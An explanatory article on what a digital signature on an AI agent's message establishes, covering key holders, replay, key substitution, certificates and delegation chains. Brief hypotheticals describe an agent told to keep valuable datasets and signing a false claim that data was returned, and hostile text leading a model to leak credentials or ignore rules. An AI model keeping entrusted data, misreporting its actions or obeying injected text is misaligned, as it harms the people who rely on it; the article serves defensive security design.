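# What a digital signature on an AI agent's message actually establishes

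## What is a digital signature, and what is "the agent" that signs?

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret, and that anyone can check without knowing the secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon developed RSA, an algorithm that could produce such signatures. Most people rely on digital signatures without noticing, for instance when a phone checks one before installing an update. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the rules for US federal agencies.

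AI agents can sign messages too. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model (a trained system that reads and writes text) and acts on the output by using tools, for example to query a database, send a file or pay a bill. When agents from two organisations deal with each other over a network, neither side can inspect the other's machine, and a signature is one of the few pieces of evidence that can be sent with a message.

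Suppose an agent receives a signed message that says, "Send me the dataset now and I will return the cleaned version tomorrow." The public key for checking the signature is published at the web address of a company called Acme, and the signature passes the check. The recipient must send the data before it gets anything in return, and it cannot take the data back afterward.

### Making a key pair, signing and verifying

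A signature scheme consists of three operations. In the first, the sender's software picks a private key at random and calculates a matching public key from it. The private key stays secret, while the public key can go on a website. The second operation takes the private key and the bytes of a message and produces a signature. The third takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no. In symbols, with *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key, *m* for the message and *σ* for the signature:

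- KeyGen() → (*sk*, *pk*)
- Sign(*sk*, *m*) → *σ*
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) → accept or reject

An honestly made signature always passes. Nobody without *sk* should be able to make a passing signature for a new message, which is roughly what cryptographers call unforgeability. The verifier is the party that receives the message and runs the third operation.

Messages vary in length, but the arithmetic of signing works on numbers of limited size. RSA and several other schemes therefore start with a hash function, which turns any string of bytes into a short string of fixed length, called the message digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or an entire dataset. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that matches a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. If someone could find two such inputs, a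 signature on one would also be valid for the other. EdDSA, a newer scheme, takes the message itself as input and hashes it internally.

RSA with toy numbers shows how a signature works. Suppose Acme picks two primes, 61 and 53, and publishes their product, *n* = 3233, and an exponent, *e* = 17. Its private key, *d*, must make *e* × *d* leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. Acme can calculate *d* = 2753 because it knows the primes, and 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Suppose the message hashes to 2790.

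- To sign, Acme's software raises 2790 to the power 2753 and keeps the remainder on division by 3233. The result, 65, is the signature.
- To verify, the recipient raises 65 to the power 17 and keeps the remainder on division by 3233. That gives 2790. The recipient then hashes the message that actually arrived and compares the two numbers.

If someone changes "tomorrow" to "next year", the message will hash to a different number and the check will fail. Anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 × 53 can also work out *d*, which takes seconds with numbers this small. Real keys use a product several hundred digits long, which nobody knows how to factor with existing computers. Real RSA signatures also pad the digest first, because the unpadded version above is open to forgery. NIST warns that the algorithms in its standard are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer.

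Anyone with a copy of a private key can use it to produce valid signatures. NIST reserves the word "owner" for the party authorised to use the key, so "key holder" is a more neutral term for any person or program able to sign with it, rightfully or not. A key may have several holders from the start. If a hosting company generates a key pair for a customer, the company also knows the private key, and the customer has to trust it not to sign in the customer's name.

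A key pair also doesn't identify its holder. As NIST illustrates, anyone can generate one, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Something else has to link the key to a party. In the example, that is Acme's web address. In other cases it may be a certificate, which is a signed statement by an issuer that a public key belongs to a named party.

### How a signature differs from a password or an API key

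Someone who logs in with a password sends the secret itself to the verifier. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US guidelines on digital login, requires the verifier to receive the password over a protected channel and store only a salted hash of it (a scrambled form that makes guessing slow). The verifier still has the actual password briefly, and a fake site gets it too if the user types it in there.

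An API key has the same weakness. It is a long string that a program sends with each request to an online service, and anyone who has the string can send it. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, the key identifies the project making the call, not the person using it, and a thief can keep using a stolen key indefinitely unless the owner revokes or regenerates it. Security engineers call this type of credential a bearer credential. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) add in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that a counterfeit or compromised server can present a credential it receives elsewhere, posing as the program that sent it.

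A signer can prove that it holds a secret key without sending the key. In the login procedure that NIST describes for cryptographic keys, the verifier generates a fresh random number of at least 64 bits, the other side typically signs it, and the verifier checks the result. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper cannot reuse a recorded signature to log in later. If the scheme uses key pairs, the verifier stores only public keys, so an attacker who copies its files gets no key that can sign.

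Many agents do not have their own key pair. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. If three agents share one API key, the service they call cannot tell from the key which of them is calling. Key pairs would be an improvement, but the server would still have to know what each key holder may do. In the protocol by Fett and colleagues, a client proves by signature that it holds a private key, and they state that a valid proof is "not sufficient alone to make access control decisions".

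### What "the agent" consists of

When "the agent" signs a message, usually one thing has written the text and another has made the signature. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, describes an agent as a program running in a loop. The program gathers text and sends it to a language model, uses the model's reply to help select a tool, calls the tool, and sends the result back to the model, repeating until the task is done. The draft forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text in the model's input could cause the model to disclose them. If Acme follows that rule, a model wrote the promise about the cleaned dataset and ordinary software around the model signed it. The recipient cannot tell from the signature whether Acme follows the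 rule.

The program and the model are only part of what people mean by "the agent". Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things: the trained model, its configured deployment, the process now running, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add a fifth, the organisation that sets the agent up and answers for it.

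The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Two companies that run the same weights have the same model, even if one uses it for customer service and the other for cleaning data. Their agents differ in configuration, meaning the instructions, memory and tools that turn a model into a particular agent. An instance is one running copy of that agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a single configuration may run as thousands of instances at once.

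The other two are people or organisations. The operator runs the agent: it chooses the model, writes the instructions, supplies the keys. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. Operator and principal can coincide, as when Acme's agent cleans data for Acme, but a customer may equally well be using an agent that Acme runs. (Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more widely, for every party whose authority or accountability bears on an action, the agent included.)

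### One key, one week

Suppose Acme keeps the same key pair from Monday to Friday, and its agent sends the dataset message every day.

On Monday Acme replaces the model with its supplier's new version, so the weights change. On Tuesday an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions and adds a line about keeping any dataset that looks valuable. On Wednesday the server crashes, and a new instance starts on another machine. On Thursday Acme hands the service over to a contractor, who signs through the same system. By Friday the agent is collecting data for an insurance company instead of for Acme's own research. The agent sends a signed message each day, and all five signatures pass against the same public key. A recipient who checks only the signatures can't tell that anything has changed.

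Over the weekend, Acme generates a new key pair and posts the new public key at its web address, but changes nothing else. Replacing keys like this is good practice. Kasselman and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, while a separate identifier for the agent stays fixed. A recipient who had saved last week's public key to recognise Acme's agent would now mistake the unchanged agent for a different one.

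*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes a way to close part of this gap. It notes that earlier approaches to cryptographic identity did not tie a network's weights to the agent's key, and proposes calculating the weights from the private key by a fixed formula, with a proof that a public blockchain checks at every step. It would then be detectable if someone replaced the weights but kept the key. The method does not obviously carry over to a commercial language model, whose weights come from training, and the operator could still halt or seize the agent.

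### Disposition

Even a recipient who knew the weights, the configuration, the instance, the operator and the principal would not know whether the cleaned dataset will arrive. That depends largely on the agent's disposition, which is how it tends to act across situations, including ones nobody has yet observed. The disposition results from the other parts working together on whatever input arrives, so Acme can replace the weights or edit the instructions but cannot replace or sign the disposition separately. Outsiders have to infer it from the agent's conduct.

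Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same weights can give different outputs on the same input. That is true of most deployed models, but a credential could not guarantee the behavior of a perfectly repeatable agent either. Such an agent might return fifty small datasets and still keep the first very valuable one, because no earlier case was like it. Even an agent reliably inclined to return data will fail to do so if its operator shuts it down before it can.

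### What the recipient needs to know

Before it sends anything, the recipient of Acme's message has several questions to answer:

1. Did anyone alter the message after the key holder signed it?
2. Who sent it? It may have been Acme, a contractor working for Acme, or someone who has got hold of Acme's private key.
3. For whom is the sender acting? As Surapani and colleagues stress, knowing which agent made a request does not establish that the agent may act for a particular person. That takes delegation, a grant by one party that lets another act for it within stated limits.
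4. Which model wrote the message, and under what configuration? Test results for one model may say little about another, and Tuesday's new instructions could matter more than either.
5. Will the sender keep the promise? The recipient has to decide today, and the only direct evidence will arrive tomorrow, or fail to.

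## What exactly does a valid signature prove?

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme with a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest signer. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, describe the standard version:

1. The challenger generates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages it likes and gets back a valid signature on each. It can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
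3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature passes the check and the challenger never signed that message.

A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. (The usual abbreviation is EUF-CMA, for existential unforgeability under an adaptive chosen message attack.) *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) defines "negligible" exactly. For every constant *c*, the chance of winning must drop below 1/*λ*ᶜ once the security parameter *λ*, which governs the key length, is large enough. For a real key of fixed length, engineers have to judge what running time and chance of success are acceptable for an attacker.

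The rules deliberately favour the attacker. The attacker can get the victim to sign any message it chooses, which few real attackers can do, and it wins by forging a signature on any new message, even gibberish. A scheme that is secure under these rules is also secure against weaker attackers.

An attacker can win the game against the toy RSA key from the previous section if Acme signs numbers directly, without hashing or padding them. The attacker asks for a signature on 2790 and receives 65. In unpadded RSA, the product of two signatures is a valid signature on the product of the two messages, so the attacker multiplies 65 by itself and keeps the remainder on division by 3233, which is 992. 992 is then a valid signature on 2790 × 2790, which leaves a remainder of 2269. The challenger never signed 2269, so the attacker has won after one request. Hashing stops this attack because the attacker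 would need a message whose digest is the resulting product, and it cannot find one when the digest is 256 bits long.

### From the game to a conclusion

If the signature on Acme's message is valid, the recipient can conclude that someone who could use the private key signed exactly those bytes at some time. The only other possibility is that someone without the key forged the signature, which is practically impossible if the scheme is unforgeable.

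The game's rules require the challenger to keep the private key secret, but the game doesn't test whether Acme does the same. If a thief or a hosting company has a copy, the "key holder" may be either of them.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the key holder read the message or believed it. In an AI agent, ordinary software may sign whatever text the model produces, so the message "I returned your dataset this morning" can have a valid signature even if the dataset was never returned.

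A valid signature doesn't prove when the message was signed. The signer supplies any date inside the message, and verification doesn't check whether that date is accurate, so a key holder can sign a message today and date it last month.

### How signed web traffic works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs a large network that sits in front of other companies' websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. The current version of the text, dated 1 September 2026, is a working group draft and not yet a standard.

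An agent that follows the protocol adds three headers to each HTTP request, the message with which a program asks a web server for something. One header holds the signature. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the third gives the web address where the agent publishes its public keys. The sample request in the draft asks a server for a single page:

| Part of the sample request | Does the signature cover it? |
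|---|---|
| Host name of the receiving server | Yes |
| Web address where the agent publishes its keys | Yes |
| Creation time: 1700000000 | Yes |
| Expiry time: 1700011111 | Yes |
| Key identifier (a hash of the public key) | Yes |
| Label that names the protocol | Yes |
| Method: GET, meaning "retrieve this" | No |
| Path: /path/to/resource | No |
| Body (empty in the sample) | No |

The times count seconds from the start of 1970, so the signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, a little over three hours, from 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023. During that time, anyone with a copy of the request can change the path, replace "retrieve" with "delete", or attach a body, and the signature will still pass at the same server. Meunier and Major point this out and advise agents to sign the method and path as well, but the protocol doesn't require it.

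If Acme's agent puts "I will return the cleaned version tomorrow" in the body of a request signed like the sample, the signature does not cover that promise. Anyone who handles the request in transit could change the promise without invalidating the signature.

To prevent this, the agent can put a hash of the body in a header and have the signature cover that header. Meunier and Major don't require it. Most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold an entire body in memory instead of sending it piece by piece. Making the hash optional is sensible for web crawlers, but it is a poor default for agents that make agreements. Before relying on a sentence in a signed request, the recipient has to check that it falls under one of the parts listed as covered by the signature.

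### Replay

Even a signature that covers the whole request doesn't stop someone from resending it unaltered, which is called a replay. If Acme's agent asks for a dataset and someone resends the request an hour later, the signature is valid both times. A web server answers whoever sent the request, so the second copy of the dataset goes to the person who replayed it.

Encryption in transit keeps most eavesdroppers from copying a signature. But many websites receive their traffic through a proxy, a separate machine that decrypts the traffic and passes it on, so the proxy receives every signature before the website does. A server that logs complete requests also leaves copies for anyone who can read the logs.

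Expiry times limit how long a copy is useful, and Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. A nonce gives stronger protection. The signer includes this single-use value in the signed bytes, so the verifier can refuse any request whose nonce it has already seen. The protocol lets each verifier decide whether to require nonces.

A large website runs on many servers, and if each keeps its own list of used nonces, two copies of a request that reach two servers at the same moment could both get through. To prevent this, the verifier has to look up and record each nonce in a list shared by all its servers, in one indivisible step. If the shared list goes down, the verifier can still check signatures, but a valid signature is no longer evidence against a replay.

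Meunier and Major warn against reusing signatures. Anyone who has a copy of a reused signature can present it for as long as it remains valid, as with the API keys in the previous section. Reuse can be tempting because web software can compress a header that repeats but not one that changes every time.

### Finding the right key

The verifier also has to find the public key. It reads the web address in the request, uses an encrypted connection to fetch the list of keys published there, picks the key that matches the key identifier, and checks the signature. Until then, the address is only the sender's claim. If the address doesn't respond and the verifier has no saved copy of the list, it can't link the request to that address. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as "unverified" rather than invalid, because a server outage isn't evidence about the signer.

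Verifiers save the keys they fetch to avoid fetching them again for every request, and a mistake in how they do this can defeat the whole scheme. Suppose an attacker, Mallory, publishes her key at her own web address and sends a legitimate request, and the verifier saves the key. She then sends a second request that gives Acme's address but her own key identifier, and signs it with her private key.

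A verifier that stores keys by identifier alone retrieves Mallory's key, uses it to validate the signature, and records the request as coming from Acme. Acme is unlikely to find out, and it can't prevent this by replacing its keys, because the verifier never checks Acme's list.

Mallory's signature is valid, and it proves that she signed a request containing Acme's address. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key together. The verifier then finds no record pairing Mallory's key with Acme's address, and if it fetches Acme's list, the key isn't there either.

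### What the verifier may conclude

If a signature passes after a correct lookup, Meunier and Major conclude that a holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. They add that the signature doesn't identify the agent's operator, and doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission to make the request. The identity that servers can verify "with confidence", according to their abstract, is a web address, which may be less than a reader expects.

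A web address is still useful because it lets a website recognise an agent it has dealt with before, and limit its requests or block it. This works for agents that want to be recognised, but one that has misbehaved can abandon its address and set up another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

### When a second key fits the same signature

The unforgeability game has a single public key, which the challenger generates honestly, so it doesn't cover an attacker who creates her own key under which an existing signature verifies.

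Mallory can do this with the toy numbers. Acme's signature is 65, the message hashes to 2790, and Acme's public key is *n* = 3233 with *e* = 17. Mallory picks two primes of her own, 47 and 83, whose product is 3901. She then searches for an exponent that turns 65 into 2790, and finds 837:

- 65 raised to the power 837 leaves a remainder of 2790 on division by 3901, so Acme's signature on Acme's message also passes under Mallory's public key.
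- Mallory has a working private key to go with it, 685, because 837 × 685 = 573,345 = 152 × (46 × 82) + 1.

She didn't need to factor 3233 or learn Acme's private key. At realistic key lengths, she would have to choose her primes carefully to keep the search for an exponent manageable. She hasn't won the game, because Acme did sign the message. But she can show people Acme's message and a key of her own that fits the signature, and claim that she signed it.

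This is key substitution. Let's Encrypt, a service that issues certificates to websites automatically, was developing a protocol called ACME (no relation to the company in the example), and an early version was vulnerable to this attack. As Cremers and colleagues explain, an applicant proved control of a website by, for instance, placing a signed challenge in the site's domain records. An attacker could find an old signed challenge still in the records, construct a new RSA key pair that fitted the signature, and claim to have placed the challenge. The certificate authority would then have issued the attacker a certificate for someone else's website. Jackson and colleagues write that the flaw would have exposed every domain that used Let's Encrypt.

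They also found new attacks on two other protocols that researchers had already proved secure with automated tools. Even experts had read too much into a valid signature, since the tools relied on the assumption that a signature verifies under only one key, which the standard definition doesn't guarantee.

The definition also permits the signer to cheat. With some schemes, a signer can deliberately choose a weak key for which one signature fits two different messages. How much of this is possible depends on the scheme:

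| Scheme | Can an outsider fit a second key to an existing signature? | Can a signer make one signature fit two messages? | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-PSS | Yes | Probably not, but unproven | Jackson and colleagues |
| Ed25519, IETF version | No | Yes | Jackson and colleagues |
| Ed25519, version in the LibSodium software library | No | No | Cremers and colleagues |
| CRYSTALS-Dilithium | No | No | Cremers and colleagues |
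| FALCON | Yes | No | Cremers and colleagues |

The last two are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the table describes the versions submitted to a NIST competition by 2021. So a scheme can resist a stronger attacker in the unforgeability game and still allow key substitution, which LibSodium's Ed25519 prevents. Cremers and colleagues offer a general fix that gives a scheme both protections and lengthens each signature by one hash digest.

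Some schemes also let an outsider alter a signature without making it invalid. This is harmless in ordinary use, but a verifier that detects replays by remembering old signatures would accept the altered copy as new. Remembering nonces instead avoids this, because the nonce is part of the signed message.

Meunier and Major's protocol works with both RSA-PSS and Ed25519, but it happens to protect against key substitution because the key identifier, which the signature covers, is a hash of the public key. The bytes Acme signed therefore contain the hash of Acme's key, which doesn't match any key Mallory constructs. Altering the message and fitting a key to it wouldn't help her either, because she would have to put the key's hash in the message before calculating the key. The protection depends on the verifier recalculating the hash. A verifier that trusts the label attached to a key in a published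 list could still be fooled.

### Is a signed action "incorruptible proof"?

Some proposals for agent identity claim that signatures prove much more. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of an agent's model, its measured behaviour, its key pair, and its owner and permissions. The paper states that any action an agent signs with its key pair creates "an incorruptible proof".

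They prove a more modest result, that an attacker without the agent's private key has only a negligible chance of authenticating as that agent. The proof assumes that the signature scheme meets the standard EUF-CMA security definition and that no two agents share an identifier. I see no reason to doubt the theorem, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has the key, and they acknowledge elsewhere that in traditional systems a stolen or cloned key is enough to authenticate.

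The theorem also covers only Mallory posing as the agent, not Mallory claiming the agent's signed action as her own, which EUF-CMA security permits. The system derives an agent's identifier from its public key, so a substituted key would have a different identifier. If the signature scheme allows key substitution and the signed bytes don't name the agent, one signed action could be valid for two registered identifiers.

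A signature on "I deleted the file" proves that someone with the key signed the sentence, but not that the file was deleted. The claim by Ramil and colleagues is better supported for payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, because the signed message is itself the instruction that the ledger carries out and publicly records. Even so, the record shows only that someone with the key gave the instruction. "Tamper-evident record" would be a fair description, since any change to the signed bytes makes the signature check fail.

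### Non-repudiation

Ramil and colleagues also claim "mathematical non-repudiation" for the signed record that links an owner to an agent. Non-repudiation means a signer cannot successfully deny having signed. It matters most when something has gone wrong and one side has to convince an outsider.

Digital signatures have an advantage over shared secret keys in a dispute. When two parties authenticate messages with a shared key, either of them could have produced any message, and an arbitrator can't tell which one did. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in their protocol partly for this reason. With a key pair, the recipient can check Acme's signature but can't make one. If the cleaned dataset never arrives, the recipient can show an arbitrator the signed promise, and Acme can't plausibly claim that the recipient made it up.

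Acme can still claim that someone stole its key. The signature can't disprove this, because a thief's signature looks exactly like Acme's own. Acme can also claim that the signature didn't cover the message body. If it chose a weak key in advance, it may be able to produce a second, harmless message that fits the same signature. The arbitrator would have to settle these points with other evidence, such as access logs, the list of message parts the signature covers, or the rules of the signature scheme. A ruling against Acme wouldn't bring the dataset back, and Ramil and colleagues concede that their system can show who is liable but can't compel payment beyond collateral locked up beforehand.

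The recipient may also have trouble showing that the key was Acme's. It saw the key at Acme's web address, but Acme may since have replaced its keys and removed the old one from the list. A recording of the original encrypted connection won't convince an arbitrator, because the data is protected with keys that both sides hold, so the recipient could have fabricated it.

Under Meunier and Major's protocol, a key list can carry signatures made with the keys on it. These signatures show that the key holders connected themselves with Acme's address, but Mallory could produce one with her own key. The arbitrator would need a dated statement from a third party, such as a certificate, that the key belonged to Acme.

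## Who stands behind the key?

A valid signature leads back to a key, but the recipient wants to know whether it is dealing with Acme. To connect keys with people and organisations, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, defined a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, others can believe that B says the same thing. A and B may be people, companies, machines or keys. With *K* for the key behind the signature and *m* for the message, the recipient's argument runs:

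1. *K* says *m*.
2. *K* speaks for Acme.
3. Therefore Acme says *m*.

The signature check establishes only that *K* says *m*. The recipient needs separate evidence that *K* speaks for Acme.

"Says" is a technical term here, meaning that the recipient may act as though Acme had made the statement. Nobody at Acme needs to have seen it, so the term fits a message that a language model wrote and a program signed overnight.

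### Linking the key to Acme

Mallory can generate a key and use it to sign the sentence "This key speaks for Acme." The signature will pass, and the sentence is worthless. According to Lampson and colleagues, the only reason to believe that a key speaks for Acme is that Acme, or someone who already speaks for Acme, says so. They call this the handoff rule. With ⇒ for "speaks for":

If *A′* ⇒ *A*, and *A′* says (*B* ⇒ *A*), then *B* ⇒ *A*.

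Mallory's sentence fails because her key did not speak for Acme to begin with.

The key list connects *K* only with the web address where it is published. To connect *K* with Acme, the recipient must also believe that Acme runs the website, and nobody has checked that yet. Mallory might have registered acme-datasets.example and published her own key there.

A certificate can link *K* to Acme. The issuer signs the statement "*K* speaks for Acme", and by the handoff rule the recipient can accept it if the issuer's key already speaks for Acme. Anyone who relies on the issuer has already accepted that it speaks for Acme, as Lampson and colleagues point out, because the issuer could certify a key of its own under Acme's name. An issuer that lies or is fooled can make Mallory's messages pass as Acme's without anyone using Acme's private key.

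### What issuers check

The least demanding check is whether the applicant controls a web domain, as in Let's Encrypt's challenges. It tells the issuer that the applicant controlled the domain at that moment, but nothing about any company behind it. Mallory can pass this check honestly for acme-datasets.example if she controls that domain.

Other issuers check legal registration. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other registered organisation, and a verifiable LEI puts that code into a signed credential. In *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, McConvey (2026) reports on a proposal by GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, to use them for agents that make payments. Such a credential identifies an organisation that the recipient can look up, complain to or sue.

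The organisation named in a certificate may not be the one the recipient has in mind. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it, which requires the issuer to check that the company legally exists. The payments company Stripe is a different company, incorporated in Delaware. Carroll's certificate was accurate, since his company existed and he controlled it. But some browsers then displayed the company name from such certificates beside the web address or in place of it, and most visitors would have assumed the site belonged to the payments company. A registration number or LEI would have distinguished the two companies, but only for someone who already knew the right number.

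A third type of check concerns how the agent was built. Each agent that uses A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, has an Agent Card that lists its identity, network address and claimed skills. The publisher can sign the card to protect it from alteration. A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

An attacker who breaks into the place where a company stores its cards could swap in one that redirects traffic, and the program that serves the card would still pass an identity check. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes an experimental system to prevent this:

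1. An automated build job on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, proves its identity to an issuer called Fulcio.
2. Fulcio issues a certificate that links a new key to that build job and expires within minutes.
3. The job signs the card together with a record of the source code it came from.
4. A public log that nobody can edit afterwards stores the signature and certificate, and the job discards the private key.

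The recipient can conclude that a particular build job, working from particular source code, produced the card. A separate check at run time shows that the card matches the program now serving it. Red Hat acknowledges that neither check shows that the agent has the skills listed on its card.

The system also accepts cards without a build signature, even in strict mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a stored card could presumably remove the build signature too, and the card would still pass the build check.

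Registration is probably the most useful check for Acme's promise about the dataset, because the recipient mainly worries about whom to pursue if the data never comes back. A recipient that fears tampering with the agent would care more about the build. In either case, the recipient chooses the issuer. Some protocols, such as x401, which the identity company Proof launched in 2026, make this explicit. According to Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, each service decides which issuers and claims it will accept.

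### Delegation as a limited "speaks for"

The full "speaks for" relation would give most agents too much authority. If Acme's agent spoke for a customer without limits, it could sell her house. Lampson and colleagues allow a qualified version that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. This version is a natural way to describe delegation.

Suppose Ana, a customer of Acme, lets Acme's agent buy her an external drive for up to $500. The agent passes the job to a shopping sub-agent and gives it a spending limit of $200. The sub-agent orders a $300 drive.

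| Document | Who signs it | Whose key it authorises | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's grant | Ana | Acme's agent | Buy, up to $500 | Friday |
| Agent's grant | Acme's agent | Sub-agent | Buy, up to $200 | Thursday |
| Order | Sub-agent | None | One drive, $300 | |

The seller receives all three documents. It has to start from a key that it already accepts as Ana's, because otherwise Mallory could invent the whole chain. It then checks each grant in order:

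1. Signature. Ana's grant must pass under Ana's public key. The agent's grant must pass under the key that Ana's grant authorises, and so on down the chain.
2. Scope. Each grant must allow no more than the grant before it. $200 is less than $500, so the agent's grant passes.
3. Expiry. No grant may have run out. On Wednesday both are still good.
4. Revocation. Nobody who signed a grant may have withdrawn it since.

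Finally, the seller checks that the order's signature is valid under the sub-agent's key and that the order falls within the last grant. The order is for $300 and the last grant allows only $200, so the seller must refuse it, even though all three signatures are valid and Ana had allowed up to $500. In general, if *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the spending limits along a chain of *n* grants, an order at price *p* can pass only if *p* ≤ min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ).

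A less careful seller might check the signatures, see Ana's $500 limit and ship the drive. That would defeat the purpose of the sub-agent's $200 limit, which Acme may have set because it trusts the sub-agent less than Ana trusts Acme.

If the agent had written "$800" in its grant, the seller could reject the chain or apply Ana's $500 limit. Either would protect Ana, but rejection seems better because an agent that tries to grant more authority than it has is either broken or dishonest, and someone should find out.

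Time limits work the same way. Even if the agent's grant ran until next month, the sub-agent's authority would still end on Friday, when Ana's does. Lampson and colleagues state the general rule that a set of credentials lasts only as long as its shortest-lived part.

Revocation is harder because the seller needs up-to-date information. The service that supplies it must always be online, which makes it easier to attack. In Lampson and colleagues' design, a well-protected machine, usually offline, signs a long-lived statement, and an online machine countersigns it for short periods. The verifier requires both signatures. An attacker who takes over the online machine can keep countersigning a grant that Ana has withdrawn, but can't create a new one.

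Checking each chain separately doesn't control total spending. Acme's agent could give three sub-agents $200 each. Every grant is narrower than Ana's, and every $200 order passes, but together they cost Ana $600. A sub-agent could also use its grant twice if the wording doesn't make clear whether $200 is the limit per order or in total. Someone has to track the total across all the chains, and the obvious candidate is the company that holds Ana's payment card.

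A grant also has to be explicit. Acme's agent can't delegate just by adding its own signature around the sub-agent's order, because an outer signature doesn't express delegation under the IETF draft on signed web requests.

### How OAuth records who is acting

Most online services handle delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar receives an access token, which it presents to the airline with each request. It never learns the traveller's airline password.

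Many AI agents skip this and act as the user, for example by using a browser where she is logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. The service records every action as Ana's, so if an order goes wrong, its logs can't show whether she or her agent placed it.

With delegation, the token contains two identities. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies Ana, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies Acme's agent. The service can then record that Acme's agent placed the order on Ana's behalf, and it can block the agent from doing things that Ana could do herself. The server that issues the token usually signs it, so the service still relies on that server's assertion that Ana agreed.

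South and colleagues propose that users sign for themselves. Their design has three tokens:

- An ID token describes the user. It comes from an OpenID provider, the type of service behind "log in with" buttons.
- An agent ID token describes the agent, and may include its capabilities and known limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, authorises the agent. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with the limits of the grant, an expiry time and an address for checking revocation.

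The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Ana's delegation token to a different agent. A service can also learn something about the agent before granting it access. South and colleagues describe a medical portal that gives an agent access to a patient's records, which include a video assessment. The agent can process only text, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat in the agent's diagnosis. If the agent's token had included this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

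South and colleagues spend much of the paper on how to write the limits. Ana would find it easiest to write a sentence, such as "don't touch my private emails". But a model might interpret "private" differently in different contexts, and hostile text could make it ignore the rule. South and colleagues consider natural language too unreliable to be the only control. Formal permission languages are exact and ordinary software can enforce them, but they suit lists of files and accounts better than open-ended tasks.

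As a compromise, South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, which the user then reviews and corrects. They leave open how reliably models do this. This approach also depends on users reading what they approve, and South and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead users to click "yes" without looking.

### AP2's signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. The protocol's signed grants are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each can be open, setting constraints on a future purchase, or closed, approving one exact purchase.

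Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out how the protocol works when the user is away:

1. Ana's shopping agent drafts open mandates with constraints, such as a list of permitted sellers and a price range. A program called the Trusted Surface displays them to Ana and obtains her approval. Each signed mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
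2. Ana leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs the resulting checkout.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed checkout, which ties the payment to those exact goods.
4. The seller checks the Checkout Mandates. The credential provider, which holds Ana's payment details, checks the Payment Mandates. Each verifies the signatures and hashes, and tests the purchase against every constraint it has received.
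5. If everything passes, the credential provider releases a payment credential and the sale goes through. The agent receives signed receipts.

In Lampson's terms, the open mandates make the agent's key speak for Ana, but only about purchases that meet the constraints. If Ana is present, she approves the closed mandates herself, so she doesn't need to delegate to the agent's key.

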